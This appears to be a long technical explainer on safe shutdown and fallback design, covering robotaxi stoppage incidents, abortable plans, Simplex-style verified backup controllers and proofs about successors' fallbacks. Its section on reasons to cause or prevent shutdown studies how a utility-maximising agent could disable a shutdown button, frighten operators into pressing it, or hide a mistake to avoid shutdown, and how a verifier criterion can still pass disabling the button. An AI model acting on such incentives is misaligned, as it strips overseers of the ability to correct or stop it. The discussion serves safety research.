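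According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), the software responded to a collision by either pulling the car out of traffic or keeping it where it was, depending on factors such as the location and severity of the impact. It misclassified this collision as a side impact and pulled the car over. According to Koopman, the car might have dragged the pedestrian as far as 100 feet. It stopped earlier because one wheel was spinning against her body, and the abnormal motion triggered a different, more cautious kind of shutdown.

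Cruise's remote staff were connected to the car within five seconds of the impact and could see and hear what had happened. Koopman argues that a car should wait briefly for such help before it moves after a collision. Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars for a software update that would have kept the car still. Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash* quotes the company's estimate that, before the update, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

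### Cars that stopped in traffic

Koopman suspects that Cruise was eager to clear the road partly because the public had criticized robotaxis for stopping and blocking traffic. Two years later, many of Waymo's cars in San Francisco did the same.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of the city and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go, and they wait in place for an answer. The company introduced these checks out of caution when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller outages, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). From about 5 pm, the cars sent far more requests than usual, and answers took longer. Some cars stood still at dark intersections, and Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

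In a filing to the state regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that counted as needing outside help. More than 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo pointed out that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so the total overstates the effect of the confirmation checks. The cars drove through more than 7,000 dark signals successfully. But *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) describes a hearing where a city supervisor showed video of fire trucks and buses stuck behind stationary Waymos.

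A safe stop can become unsafe when many cars make it at once. Suppose ten remote workers can each answer two requests a minute. If 15 requests arrive every minute, the workers can keep up and no car waits long. If 30 arrive, the queue grows by ten a minute, so after half an hour 300 cars are waiting and a new request takes 15 minutes to reach the front. A proof that one car can safely wait for help would therefore have to include how many other cars are likely to need help at the same time. The legal research centre Stanford CIS also noted that some stopped robotaxis were blocking others, and that this is difficult to clear up if the company handles each car separately.

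Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in such requests and a way to tell its cars that an area has lost power. Other failures followed in 2026. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) reports that at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in the road in the Chinese city of Wuhan on the evening of 31 March. Gioino (2026) reported that some passengers were trapped for up to two hours. Caixin Global (2026) reported that a suspected system failure had triggered safety stops and that some of the cars stopped on an expressway. A stationary car is much less safe there than on a side street. The police reported no injuries, but there were minor collisions, and Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (2026) mentions videos that seem to show other vehicles hitting the stopped cars from behind.

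A safe place to stop may not stay safe. On the Fourth of July, Waymos idling in San Francisco's holiday gridlock ran out of charge and blocked traffic for hours (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*). In November, Waymo paused its service in the city again after several cars could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, has identified a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with first responders and has called on developers to deal with it.

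### The right shutdown for another situation

In four of these cases, it is fairly clear what the designers had prepared for and what they got instead:

| Case | Situation in which the shutdown made sense | Situation in which it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Ariane 5 | A random fault in one unit, with a healthy spare | A design error in both units |
| Fukushima | An emergency with power for the cooling system | An earthquake and tsunami that cut off the power |
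| Cruise | A side impact, after which the car can clear the road | A pedestrian trapped under the car |
| Waymo | An occasional dark signal, with a remote worker free to answer | A power cut, with many cars asking at once |

In each of them, the equipment did more or less what its designers had specified. The investigation that Cruise commissioned identified no hardware or software failure in the car, although the design was clearly inadequate. A proof that the software carries out the shutdown correctly would not have prevented any of these accidents. Designers need to prove that the shutdown keeps the system within acceptable states from every state in which it can start. They are likely to overlook some of those states, because a shutdown usually begins after something they did not expect.

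The event that triggers a shutdown can also make it less safe. The earthquake stopped the reactors and cut off their power. The collision forced the Cruise car to choose a response and also hid the pedestrian from some of its sensors. If a fault may have made the agent's information about its surroundings unreliable, it is better to choose a shutdown that needs less of that information. A car that has just hit something should usually stay still, though perhaps not on an expressway.

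These cases show how shutdown fails, but not how often. Successful shutdowns must be far more common, but they seldom make the news.

### Effects that outlast the agent

A software agent's effects may continue after it shuts down, even though it has no heat or momentum. It may have built a successor, delegated tasks to other agents or to people, or left a job half finished. If A1 builds A0 and then shuts down, A0 keeps running, and a contractor with an order from A1 will still deliver.

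In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI reports that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. A job that sends 100 commands a second could send 3,500 more in that time, and stopping it doesn't cancel the commands it has already sent. Deciding to give the order can take even longer. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes an OpenAI rule that halts a process flagged by a security alert if staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under such a rule, the decision can take about 50 times as long as the halt.

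One way to stop successors and helpers is to make their permission to run expire. Suppose each agent stops unless it receives a new permission every minute. If a central system sends the permissions directly, all the agents stop within a minute of its last message. If each agent gets its permission from its parent, the delays add up, and the fifth generation of successors may run for another five minutes. A serious disadvantage is that expiry is itself a shutdown, at a time nobody chose. If the central system breaks down, every agent stops wherever it is in its work. Expiry is therefore safe only for agents that can safely stop at any point.

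### Plans that can be aborted

Whether an agent can safely stop partway through its work depends on how it planned that work. In notes on the website Arbital, Yudkowsky called a plan abortable if someone can call it off with little further impact. One of his examples was tiny self-copying machines with an off switch that also works on all the copies. Aborting a plan has to prevent the unfinished plan from doing more harm, but it need not undo what has already happened. Rolling back changes to software is a separate problem.

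Suppose a plan has n steps, and the designers provide an abort routine for use after each step k. Let cₖ be the worst harm that can follow if the agent aborts at that point. The plan is abortable within a limit L if cₖ ≤ L for every k from 0 to n. If a step takes a long time, the same must hold throughout the step. A verifier could require a proof of this before it accepts the first action, because once the agent reaches a dangerous point, it may be too late to find a safe way out.

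Suppose an agent has to replace a building's water pipe. It could remove the old pipe one day and install the new one the next, but if it shut down in between, the building would be left without water. It could also lay the new pipe beside the old one, switch the water over in a minute, and only then remove the old pipe. If shutdowns occur at random about once in 100 days, the first plan has about a 1 in 100 chance of leaving the building without water, and the second about a 1 in 144,000 chance. The second plan needs more space and may cost more, but it leads to the same result.

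Some tasks include a period when no abort is safe. During takeoff, pilots can stop on the runway only up to a speed called V1. Above that speed they have to take off even if an engine has failed, so the right response to the same fault can change from one second to the next. Designers can keep this period short, check everything before the agent enters it and provide a way to finish the manoeuvre after a fault, as Cassini's engineers did. The agent also has to reserve enough resources to carry out an abort. For example, a car that has used all its charge waiting in traffic can't drive itself to a depot.

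### Reasons to cause or prevent shutdown

So far, the agent has had no stake in whether it shuts down, but an agent that maximises expected utility will have one unless its utility function rules it out. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) studies this problem, using the title word to mean an agent's willingness to let people correct it. In the paper's model, an agent acts once, observes whether its operators have pressed a shutdown button, and acts again. The simplest design gives the agent two utility functions, a normal one that applies if nobody presses the button and one that rewards shutting down if somebody does.

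Let N be the expected utility if nobody presses the button, S the expected utility if somebody does, and p the probability of a press. The agent's overall expected utility is

(1 − p)N + pS.

If N is 10, S is 4 and p is 0.5, this comes to 7. An agent that can disable the button gets 10 instead, so it would give up as much as 3 units to do so. If S is 12, the agent gains by getting somebody to press the button, for example by frightening its operators. It is indifferent only if S equals N. Designers can't ensure this with a fixed reward for shutdown, because N changes with the circumstances.

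A more sophisticated method, which Armstrong had proposed earlier, adds a correction of N − S to the utility after a press. The sum becomes

(1 − p)N + p(S + N − S) = N,

and the agent no longer gains or loses from changing p. Soares and colleagues found problems with this too. One arises if N means the expected utility given that nobody pressed the button. Suppose a gamble pays 20 or 0 with equal probability, and the operators press the button whenever it pays 0. Given no press, the gamble always pays 20, so the agent prefers it to a certain 12, although it would average only 10 if nobody intervened. The authors call this "managing the news". They avoid it by calculating what would happen if something prevented the press, which gives 10.

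A deeper problem is that S has disappeared from the formula, so the indifferent agent gives no weight to what happens after a shutdown. It has no reason to leave its work in a safe condition, keep the button connected or build successors that obey the button. It would use the button's cable for something else if that raised N from 10 to 10.1. It would also prefer the quicker way of replacing the water pipe, since it plans as if nobody will ever interrupt it.

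A verifier does not remove these problems if its target theorem uses the same utilities. With the simple design, disabling the button with a utility penalty of 1 is worth 9 and leaving it alone is worth 7, so disabling it passes the meliorizing criterion. With the correction, disabling the button with no penalty is worth the same as leaving it alone, and it still passes because the criterion accepts ties.

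Later researchers tried other ways to make an agent accept shutdown. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) models a robot that is unsure what its operator wants. Suppose an action is worth 10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and switching off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. Waiting is worth 6 if the operator switches the robot off only when the action is bad, so the robot has a reason not to disable the switch. This reason weakens if the operator makes mistakes. With an error rate of e in both directions, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, which is less than 2 if e is above 40%. A robot that is certain the action is good gains nothing by waiting, whether or not it is right. Carey (2018), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, showed that such a robot may resist shutdown if its designers have given it a wrong model of what people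 value.

*The Shutdown Problem* (Thornley, 2024) proposes agents that have no preference between being shut down earlier and later, but can still prefer one outcome to another if both involve the same shutdown time. Unlike the indifferent agent, such an agent could in principle prefer outcomes in which the building has water, among those in which it shuts down on Tuesday. Thornley, Roman and colleagues trained simple agents of this kind in small grid worlds. The agents learned to choose at random between shorter and longer runs while doing well within each. It is hard to know how far this result applies to agents that build successors or persuade people.

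Designers of a verifier-gated agent can separately require that no action alter the shutdown mechanism, whatever the action's expected utility. The verifier can enforce this like the rule "never close the valve", by rejecting a forbidden command before the agent sends it. But the requirement covers only the mechanism, and an agent can also avoid shutdown by giving its operators no reason to press the button, for instance by hiding a mistake. Ruling that out would require a proof about what people will believe, which is much harder to provide.

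## How does a verified backup controller work?

Some machines are unsafe both when commands stop and after a shutdown. They need a safety controller, a simple program that engineers verify in advance. The Simplex architecture combines this backup with a more capable, unverified controller.

### The parts of the Simplex architecture

A Simplex system has three pieces of software:

- The unverified controller operates the machine most of the time. It corresponds to the suggester, and it may be a neural network, another company's program or a person.
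- The backup controller is simple enough to verify. It is the fallback policy πfb and has a command for every state in which it may have to start.
- The decision module chooses between their commands in every cycle. It does the verifier's job, so engineers have to verify it too.

Sha gives the example of a pump that lets a patient press a button for more morphine after surgery. Nobody can verify the patient, so the pump has to be safe whatever the patient does. Similarly, engineers certify an aircraft's autopilot to the strictest level of the aviation software standard, but the guidance system that steers it is so complex that they can certify it only to a lower level.

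The decision module checks where a steering command would take the machine, because there is often no right answer to check the command against. A wrapper around a sorting program, by contrast, can check whether the program's answer is right.

The important states are the recoverable ones, from which engineers have proved that the backup will keep the machine safe if it takes over. Every recoverable state is viable in the sense of viability theory, but a viable state may not be recoverable, because a more capable controller can sometimes save a machine that the backup can't. A better backup makes more states recoverable, which gives the unverified controller more freedom. On the Boeing 777, the backup uses control laws from the older 747, which had been in service for over 25 years when Sha described the design. The modern controller should keep the 777 within the range of flight in which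 the older laws can keep it stable.

### The switching rule and its proof

Let x be the machine's state, u a proposed command and w a disturbance such as a gust of wind. Let f(x, u, w) be the state one cycle later and R the set of recoverable states. The decision module sends u only if f(x, u, w) is in R for every disturbance the model allows. Otherwise it sends the backup controller's command, πfb(x).

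The module has to check the next state because the backup would have to start there if the module rejected the next proposal. A car that is recoverable now may not be a tenth of a second later.

The safety proof needs three premises. The machine starts in R, every state in R is acceptable, and one cycle of the backup never takes the machine out of R. It then goes by induction:

1. The state x₀ is in R.
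2. Suppose xₙ is in R. If the module accepts a proposal, the switching rule ensures that xₙ₊₁ is in R.
3. If the module rejects the proposal, or none arrives, it sends πfb(xₙ), and the third premise ensures that xₙ₊₁ is in R.
4. So every later state is in R, and the machine is always in an acceptable state.

The proof holds whatever the unverified controller does, even if it is broken or hostile, but it doesn't show that the machine will do anything useful. The rule sets an absolute limit, whereas the meliorizing criterion compares expected utilities. The check in each cycle may be simple arithmetic. From a recoverable state, at least one command always passes the check, because the backup's own command does. The module can run out of recoverable options only if one of the premises is false.

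### A car approaching an obstacle

Suppose a car drives at 20 m/s towards a fixed obstacle. It can brake at 6 m/s² and decides what to do every 0.1 seconds. The backup is to brake until the car stops, which takes v²/12 metres from speed v. A state is recoverable if the gap to the obstacle is at least that long.

| Command for the next 0.1 s | Distance covered | Speed afterwards | Distance needed to stop | Total gap needed |
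|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake at 6 m/s² | 1.97 m | 19.4 m/s | 31.36 m | 33.3 m |
| Hold speed | 2.00 m | 20.0 m/s | 33.33 m | 35.3 m |
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 2.01 m | 20.2 m/s | 34.00 m | 36.0 m |

At a gap of 35 metres, the decision module has to reject even "hold speed" and brake instead, because the car has only 1.67 metres to spare and another cycle at this speed would use up 2 metres.

Braking at the full rate leaves the spare distance unchanged. After six cycles the car has slowed to 16.4 m/s, and holding its speed for a cycle uses only 1.64 metres of the spare distance, so the module can permit that once. That leaves almost no spare distance, so the car then has to brake almost to a stop.

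*SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018), a programming framework for robots, uses a more cautious rule. Its decision module runs once every Δ seconds and switches to the backup if any possible commands could take the machine out of the safe set within 2Δ, regardless of the command proposed. If Δ is 0.1 seconds and the car can accelerate at up to 2 m/s², the worst case is 0.2 seconds of acceleration followed by braking, which takes 38.7 metres. At a gap of 37 metres, the rule brakes even if the unverified controller was about to slow down. This caution gives the backup a full period to take over.

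### Finding the recoverable states

A single formula gives the car's recoverable states, but most machines are more complicated. Engineers have several ways to find a usable set.

A Lyapunov function V assigns a number to each state, much like the energy of a pendulum with friction. V is zero at the target state and positive everywhere else, and it falls in every cycle while the backup is in control. So if V starts at or below some level c, it never rises above c. If every state with V ≤ c is acceptable, then all of those states are recoverable. According to *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021), engineers can compute both the backup and the set of recoverable states directly if the machine and its limits are linear, but no direct method exists for nonlinear ones.

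The resulting set is often small. With a quadratic V it is an ellipse, or the equivalent in more dimensions, while separate limits on each variable form a box. The largest ellipse that fits in a rectangle covers 79% of it, but with ten variables the equivalent shape covers only 0.25% of the box. Some of the excluded states may be unrecoverable, but the backup may also take over in many states where it isn't needed.

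Reachability analysis computes all the states that a machine can reach under any permitted disturbance. Engineers can work backwards from the dangerous states to find those from which the backup might fail. The remaining states, from which the backup is safe, can form a much larger set than one from a Lyapunov function, but general methods require too much computation as the number of variables grows. Linear machines avoid this problem. Mehmood and colleagues computed the reachable states of seven simulated robots, with 28 variables in total, in about 2 milliseconds.

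A control barrier function h limits how fast the machine may approach the edge of the set. It is zero at the edge and positive inside, and a command is allowed only if the next value of h is at least (1 − α) times the present one, for some α between 0 and 1. For the car, h can be the spare distance, which is 2.67 metres at a gap of 36 metres. The Simplex rule would let the car hold its speed for this cycle and then make it brake at the full 6 m/s². If α is 0.5, the car may use up only 1.33 metres in this cycle, so it has to start braking now, but only at about 2 m/s². The software chooses the permitted command closest to the proposed one, which usually gives a smoother ride. But it has to solve an optimisation problem in every cycle, and Mehmood and colleagues warn that the machine may be unsafe if the problem has no solution or the solver performs poorly.

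A shield uses a finite-state model of the machine, in which control is a game between the controller and the environment. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) defines a state as safe if the controller has a strategy that keeps the system in acceptable states whatever the environment does. An algorithm can find the safe states by starting with all acceptable states and repeatedly deleting any state where every action might lead to a deleted or unacceptable one.

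In the earlier example of the 100-litre tank, levels are in steps of 5 litres and the agent makes one decision a minute. At 100 litres with the valve closed, the tank overflows within a minute whatever the agent does, so the algorithm deletes that state. It also deletes 100 litres with the valve a minute from open. On the next pass, it deletes 95 litres with the valve closed, because waiting and opening both lead to deleted states. At 90 litres, opening the valve still avoids the deleted states, so the algorithm stops. The resulting table permits waiting at levels up to 85 litres, but at 90 it permits only opening the valve.

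*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes placing a shield either before a learning agent, where it lists the safe actions the agent can choose from, or after the agent, where it replaces the chosen action only if that action is unsafe. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) automates the method for small grid worlds that contain lava or a pursuer. The software computes the shield once, before training, and assumes that the pursuer makes the worst possible moves for the agent. The agent then doesn't have to learn by trial and error how to avoid capture. A grid world needs no separate model because it is already finite, but a robot's designers have to prove that their model covers everything the robot can do.

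In the last method, software looks in every cycle for one plan that would bring the machine from its next state to safety, rather than computing a set. If the plan passes a check, the next state is recoverable.

| Method | Work in advance | Work in each cycle | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov function | Find a function that falls under the backup | Evaluate it | May exclude many recoverable states |
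| Reachability analysis | Compute the set | Look up the next state | Expensive with many variables |
| Control barrier function | Find a suitable function | Solve an optimisation problem | The solver may fail |
| Shield | Solve a game on a finite model | Look up the permitted actions | The model must cover the real machine |
| Fail-safe plan | Prove which final states are safe | Find and check a plan | The search may fail or take too long |

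### Checking a new plan in every cycle

Pek (2020), in *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification*, developed the last method for cars. An ordinary planner, which nobody has to trust, proposes the car's next movements. The safety software computes every place that other road users could occupy if they obey the traffic rules. It then looks for a fail-safe trajectory that branches off from the proposed one, avoids those places and ends in a state where the car can remain safe indefinitely. If the software finds one, the car continues as proposed; otherwise, the car follows the fail-safe trajectory the software found earlier.

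The induction works as before, except that the car now always has a checked plan in memory. In *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020) call the guarantee "legal safety", meaning that the car doesn't cause an accident as long as everyone else behaves legally. Someone who breaks the rules may still hit it.

Mehmood and colleagues' Black-Box Simplex design doesn't require anyone to verify the backup controller. The main controller, also unverified, proposes a command, and the backup extends it into a sequence that should keep the machine safe forever if it keeps repeating the last command. The decision module simulates the sequence, or computes all possible results if the model includes disturbances. If the sequence passes, the module stores it in place of the old one. Otherwise, the module continues with the stored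 sequence.

This design is close to a verifier-gated agent, since each proposal comes with evidence that the module can check. Even if the backup is wrong, late or hostile, the machine stays safe as long as it starts with a safe sequence, the check is correct and the model is accurate. A module could satisfy this safety theorem by rejecting everything, so Mehmood and colleagues also prove that the unverified controller keeps full control if all its commands are recoverable, the backup finds a safe sequence whenever one exists, and the module accepts every safe sequence. Real systems rarely meet the last two conditions, so they will sometimes intervene unnecessarily.

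In one simulation, F-16 aircraft flew towards each other from the edge of a circle. The backup was a set of neural networks designed to prevent collisions between two aircraft. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two pass within 175 feet of each other, where anything under 500 feet counts as a near collision. Black-Box Simplex, with the minimum separation set at 1,500 feet, kept them at least 1,602 feet apart. With four aircraft, the networks alone were safe but made wide detours, keeping the closest pair 5,342 feet apart. Black-Box Simplex changed the planned routes less, with the closest pair 1,600 feet apart. It also kept 15 aircraft at least 1,500.5 feet apart.

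The computation might be too slow for real aircraft. A laptop simulated each aircraft about 55 times faster than real time. If it simulated 15 aircraft one after another, it could cover only about the next 7 seconds of flight in the 2 seconds between decisions, but a 90-degree turn takes 30 seconds even at the fastest rate. A faster computer could solve this.

The check itself can also be flawed. In another simulation, 12 robots crossed a circle, and the module rejected ten proposals. All the robots reached their targets and stayed at least 1.724 units apart, above the limit of 1.7. To establish permanent safety, the module checked that the robots' final straight paths didn't cross. But robots can collide even if their paths never cross. If a faster robot follows another on a parallel path 1 unit to the side, it will come within 1 unit of the other as it passes, which counts as a collision.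 The test for the F-16s was better because it required the distance between every pair to be growing. If two aircraft fly straight at constant speed, a distance that has started to grow keeps growing.

### How often the backup takes over

Desai and colleagues tested SOTER on a drone patrolling a small city with known, fixed obstacles and no wind. On a course between four points, an ordinary flight controller took 10 seconds on average but could hit obstacles. The verified backup took 24 seconds. A system that switched between them to protect the drone took 14 seconds, 40% longer than the ordinary controller alone.

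They also simulated 104 hours of flight over about 1,500 kilometres. The unverified controllers flew the drone more than 96% of the time. The backups took over and prevented a possible failure 109 times, about once an hour. The drone still crashed 34 times. If those crashes are in addition to the 109 rescues, the protection failed in almost a quarter of the emergencies. In every crash, the decision module had switched correctly, but the computer hadn't run the backup in time.

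Pek's method did better in road tests. A BMW stayed safe in all 127 driving experiments, though the other vehicles and pedestrians were simulated or dummies. Pek also tested the method in recorded city traffic with different planners, including one that ignored all other road users. With that planner, the safety software still stopped the car for oncoming traffic at an intersection. The car braked at up to 6 m/s², and the stop lasted less than 2 seconds. When a pedestrian stepped into the road, the car avoided a collision by switching repeatedly between the planner and the fail-safe trajectories. It averaged 6.36 m/s, slightly faster than the 6.09 m/s it averaged with a sensible planner.

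The Munich researchers measured unnecessary interventions using data from four drives in afternoon traffic. A person drove the car, and the researchers checked afterwards when the software would have intervened. In the drive with the most interventions, the software rejected 101 of 6,157 situations, or 1.6%. The researchers judged 47 of these rejections justified, mostly because the driver was too close to the car ahead or the positions of other road users were too uncertain. The other 54 were false alarms. In 33 of them, the software lacked information about who had the right of way, and in 14 the solver failed to find a trajectory even though one existed. The longest false alarm would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by 30%.

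Passengers may not mind the safety software. In a driving simulator, 31 people tried cruise control with and without it in dangerous motorway situations, and Pek reports that they felt significantly safer and more comfortable with it. However, the protected version received information about vehicles cutting in, while the ordinary one ignored them until they were in the lane, so some of the benefit may come from better information.

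### A backup for fighter pilots

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on American fighter aircraft has the longest record in regular service. Here the unverified controller is the pilot, who may faint during a sharp turn or lose track of the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) uses Auto GCAS as an example of a backup controller with one predefined manoeuvre. The aircraft rolls until its wings are level and then pulls up at five times the force of gravity.

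The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain and takes over at the last instant, though pilots can override it. Air Combat Command, which is responsible for US Air Force fighters, requires it to activate only when necessary to prevent a collision with the ground. An earlier recovery would give more margin, but it would interrupt safe low flying, and pilots might switch the system off.

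Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots since late 2014. In one case, a student pilot lost consciousness in a dive. The system began the recovery, and the pilot woke up in time to help complete it. The US Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, though the totals may differ only because the two organisations counted at different times. The laboratory attributes 75% of F-16 deaths to flying a working aircraft into the ground and estimates that the system can prevent 98% of these.

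These are real rescues, which makes them better evidence than simulations. They don't give a failure rate, because that would also require counting the emergencies in which the system didn't help. Air forces evidently consider the record good enough to expand the system's use. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports plans for two more types of American aircraft, and NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that Israel will install the system on its F-16s.

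### When the model is wrong

Every guarantee so far depends on a model of the machine and its surroundings. Suppose the road is wet and the car can brake at only 5 m/s² instead of 6. Stopping from 20 m/s then takes 40 metres. At a gap of 35 metres, the decision module brakes as designed, but the car still hits the obstacle at about 7 m/s.

Engineers can make the proof cover a range of conditions. If they assume braking at 5 m/s², the car needs 42 metres instead of 35.3 before it may hold its speed for another cycle. This protects it on a wet road but makes it brake earlier than necessary on a dry one. The same compromise applies to sensor errors. Mehmood and colleagues found that small errors in the robots' measured speeds made the range of possible positions grow steadily, because the stored commands didn't respond to new measurements. A backup that adjusts its commands as measurements arrive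 can keep this range smaller.

Assumptions about people are harder to bound. Pek's software normally assumes that pedestrians don't step in front of a passing car, since that would be illegal. In the test with the jaywalker, the researchers removed this assumption beforehand. A real car would need another component to recognise when to remove it, and the safety guarantee would depend on that component.

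*RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) adds an uncertainty monitor to the decision module. The system can then switch to the backup either because the machine is approaching the edge of its recoverable states or because of what the monitor detects. The backup is also designed to tolerate a class of physical failures, which helps if the monitor detects the problem while the backup can still handle it. A proof about the original machine doesn't show that a damaged one will still be recoverable.

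### Faults that affect both controllers

A backup is of little use if the same fault disables it. In the Ariane 5 rocket, two identical units ran the same program and failed together. Having different teams write several versions is a natural remedy, but Foo, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, summarises Sha's 2001 argument that a simple, reliable core matters more than how much the versions differ.

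A rough calculation shows why the core of the system should be simple. *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of University of Illinois slides based on Sha's, gives the probability that a system works for a time t as e^(−λt), where λ is its failure rate. Suppose λt equals a program's complexity divided by the effort its developers put into it. A program with complexity 1 and effort 10 then works with probability e^(−0.1), or 90.5%. If three teams split that effort to write separate versions and the system takes a majority vote, each version works with probability 74.1%. Even if the versions fail independently, the majority is right only 83.3% of the time. But if half the effort goes into a core with a tenth of the complexity, the core works with probability e^(−0.02), or 98.0%. The calculation ignores failures of the decision module, so that module has to be simple too.

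Different software doesn't help if both controllers, or the decision module, rely on the same faulty sensor. A University of Illinois lecture (2026) discusses the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of October 2018 and March 2019, in which an automatic system called MCAS pushed the nose down because a sensor falsely showed that it was too high. The pilots corrected this, but MCAS could activate again. If it moves the controls by 2 units each time and the pilots take back 1.5, the error grows by half a unit per round until they can no longer recover. The accidents show that an override can make a recoverable situation unrecoverable, although MCAS wasn't a verified backup in a Simplex system. A decision module should have independent evidence of the danger before it takes control from a competent pilot.

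Auto GCAS depends on satellite navigation and its terrain map, according to AFRL. A related system that also prevents mid-air collisions passed its flight tests in 2017, but the Air Force couldn't put it into service because aircraft had no suitable encrypted data link for reliably sharing their positions.

### Switching too late or too often

SOTER's 34 simulated crashes show that the backup must run on time. The proof assumed that it would run within a fixed period, but the computer's ordinary operating system didn't guarantee this. If the car in the example has exactly 33.3 metres left and its brakes start 0.3 seconds late, it hits the obstacle at 8.5 m/s. Desai and colleagues believe that a real-time operating system, which guarantees when each program runs, would prevent such crashes. Sha suggests building the backup into a separate chip, where faults in the operating system can't affect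 it. The check also needs a deadline, so Black-Box Simplex abandons a check that takes too long and uses its stored sequence.

The machine also needs a rule for returning control to the unverified controller. If it switches back as soon as the danger has passed, the unverified controller may cause the same danger in the next cycle. The induction still holds however often this happens, so the machine stays safe if the model includes the effects of switching. But frequent switching can cause jerky movements, wear out equipment and prevent progress.

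Desai and colleagues return control to the unverified controller only inside a smaller set, from which no commands could make the machine leave the safe set within 2Δ. This guarantees that controller at least one period in control. Designers can make switching rarer by choosing an even smaller set, but the slower backup then runs for longer. The drone's battery protection leaves a wide margin between switching to the backup and switching back. The backup lands the drone when its charge might soon be too low for a safe landing, and the drone can't resume its patrol until the battery is more than 85% full.

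To guarantee that control eventually returns, designers must also prove that the backup always brings the machine into the smaller set. A car that has stopped in front of a fixed obstacle may never reach that set. It is safe, but it needs a different plan, such as reversing, to continue.

When a machine has several backups, designers must also show that they work together safely. The drone has separate protection for its route, its movements and its battery, and Desai and colleagues prove that all three safety properties hold together if each module works correctly and no two modules control the same output. In *SOTER on ROS* (2020), Shivakumar, Torfah and colleagues extended the approach to several robots and reported safe operation in simulation. But one backup may depend on another. For example, a controller that lands the drone may be safe only if the movement controller also switches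 to its backup. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) uses contracts that specify what each component assumes about the others and what it guarantees. Designers then have to prove that these guarantees still hold when one component switches to its backup and the others don't.

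## What must an agent prove about the fallback of a successor it builds?

Safety controllers like those on fighter aircraft protect a machine whose software stays the same. But an agent that builds a successor or rewrites itself may replace its fallback along with everything else, and a poor replacement removes the protection that earlier proofs relied on. Soares worked out what a verifier-gated agent can prove beforehand to make replacing the fallback safe.

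The parent follows the meliorizing criterion. It has seen o and is considering an action a that installs a successor, so it must prove the usual target theorem, EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, πfb(o)). By the Vingean principle, it must do so without predicting what the successor will do.

### The four conditions

A prime marks whatever belongs to the successor: its observation o′, its policy π′, its fallback policy π′fb and the theory T′ in which its verifier checks proofs. P(o′) is the probability that the successor observes o′ after the parent takes action a, and EU′(o′, a′) is the expected utility if the successor then takes action a′. □′φ means that T′ proves φ.

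The architecture condition is that the successor takes only verified actions or its own fallback. For every o′,

π′(o′) = π′fb(o′) or □′[EU′(o′, π′(o′)) ≥ EU′(o′, π′fb(o′))].

In words, the successor either does what its fallback specifies or has a proof that its action is at least as good.

The fallback condition is that the successor's fallback is at least as good as the parent's:

Σ P(o′) · EU′(o′, π′fb(o′)) ≥ EU(o, πfb(o)).

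The left side is the average result if the parent builds the successor and the successor then uses only its fallback.

The soundness condition is that whatever T′ proves is true. For every statement φ about a number n,

□′φ(n) → φ(n).

Finally, the installation condition is that the action really installs the successor:

P(A′ = π′(O′) | O = o, do(A := a)) = 1.

Here A and A′ are the parent's and the successor's actions, O and O′ are their observations, and do(A := a) means that the parent takes action a. In words, once the parent takes action a, the successor is certain to follow the policy π′.

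The parent has to prove all four conditions in its own theory T, even if they are true. It can prove the architecture condition by reading the successor's code, which may differ from its own as long as the condition holds. None of the conditions concerns the successor's suggester, so the parent can install one that it doesn't understand. The installation condition is about the world, not just the code, because even a perfect program is useless if the parent can't write it into the robot's memory. Soares gives Botworld, a simulated grid of squares and robots, as an environment where an agent that knows the rules can prove such a condition.

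The fallback condition counts the resources used to build the successor, so a successor with the same fallback as its parent can fail it. Suppose both fallbacks are to do nothing, which is worth 0.500. If building the successor uses some electricity, the left side might be only 0.499, and the condition fails. The new fallback has to make up for this loss by itself, because the parent has no proof that the new suggester will ever find anything.

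Like the meliorizing criterion, the condition compares only averages. If the new fallback is worth 0.9 after half of the successor's possible observations and 0.2 after the other half, its average of 0.55 is higher than the value of a parent's fallback worth 0.5. Designers who need a fallback that is safe after every observation must require that separately.

### From the conditions to the target theorem

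The parent can now prove the target theorem as follows:

1. By the installation condition, the successor will follow π′, so EU(o, a) = Σ P(o′) · EU′(o′, π′(o′)).
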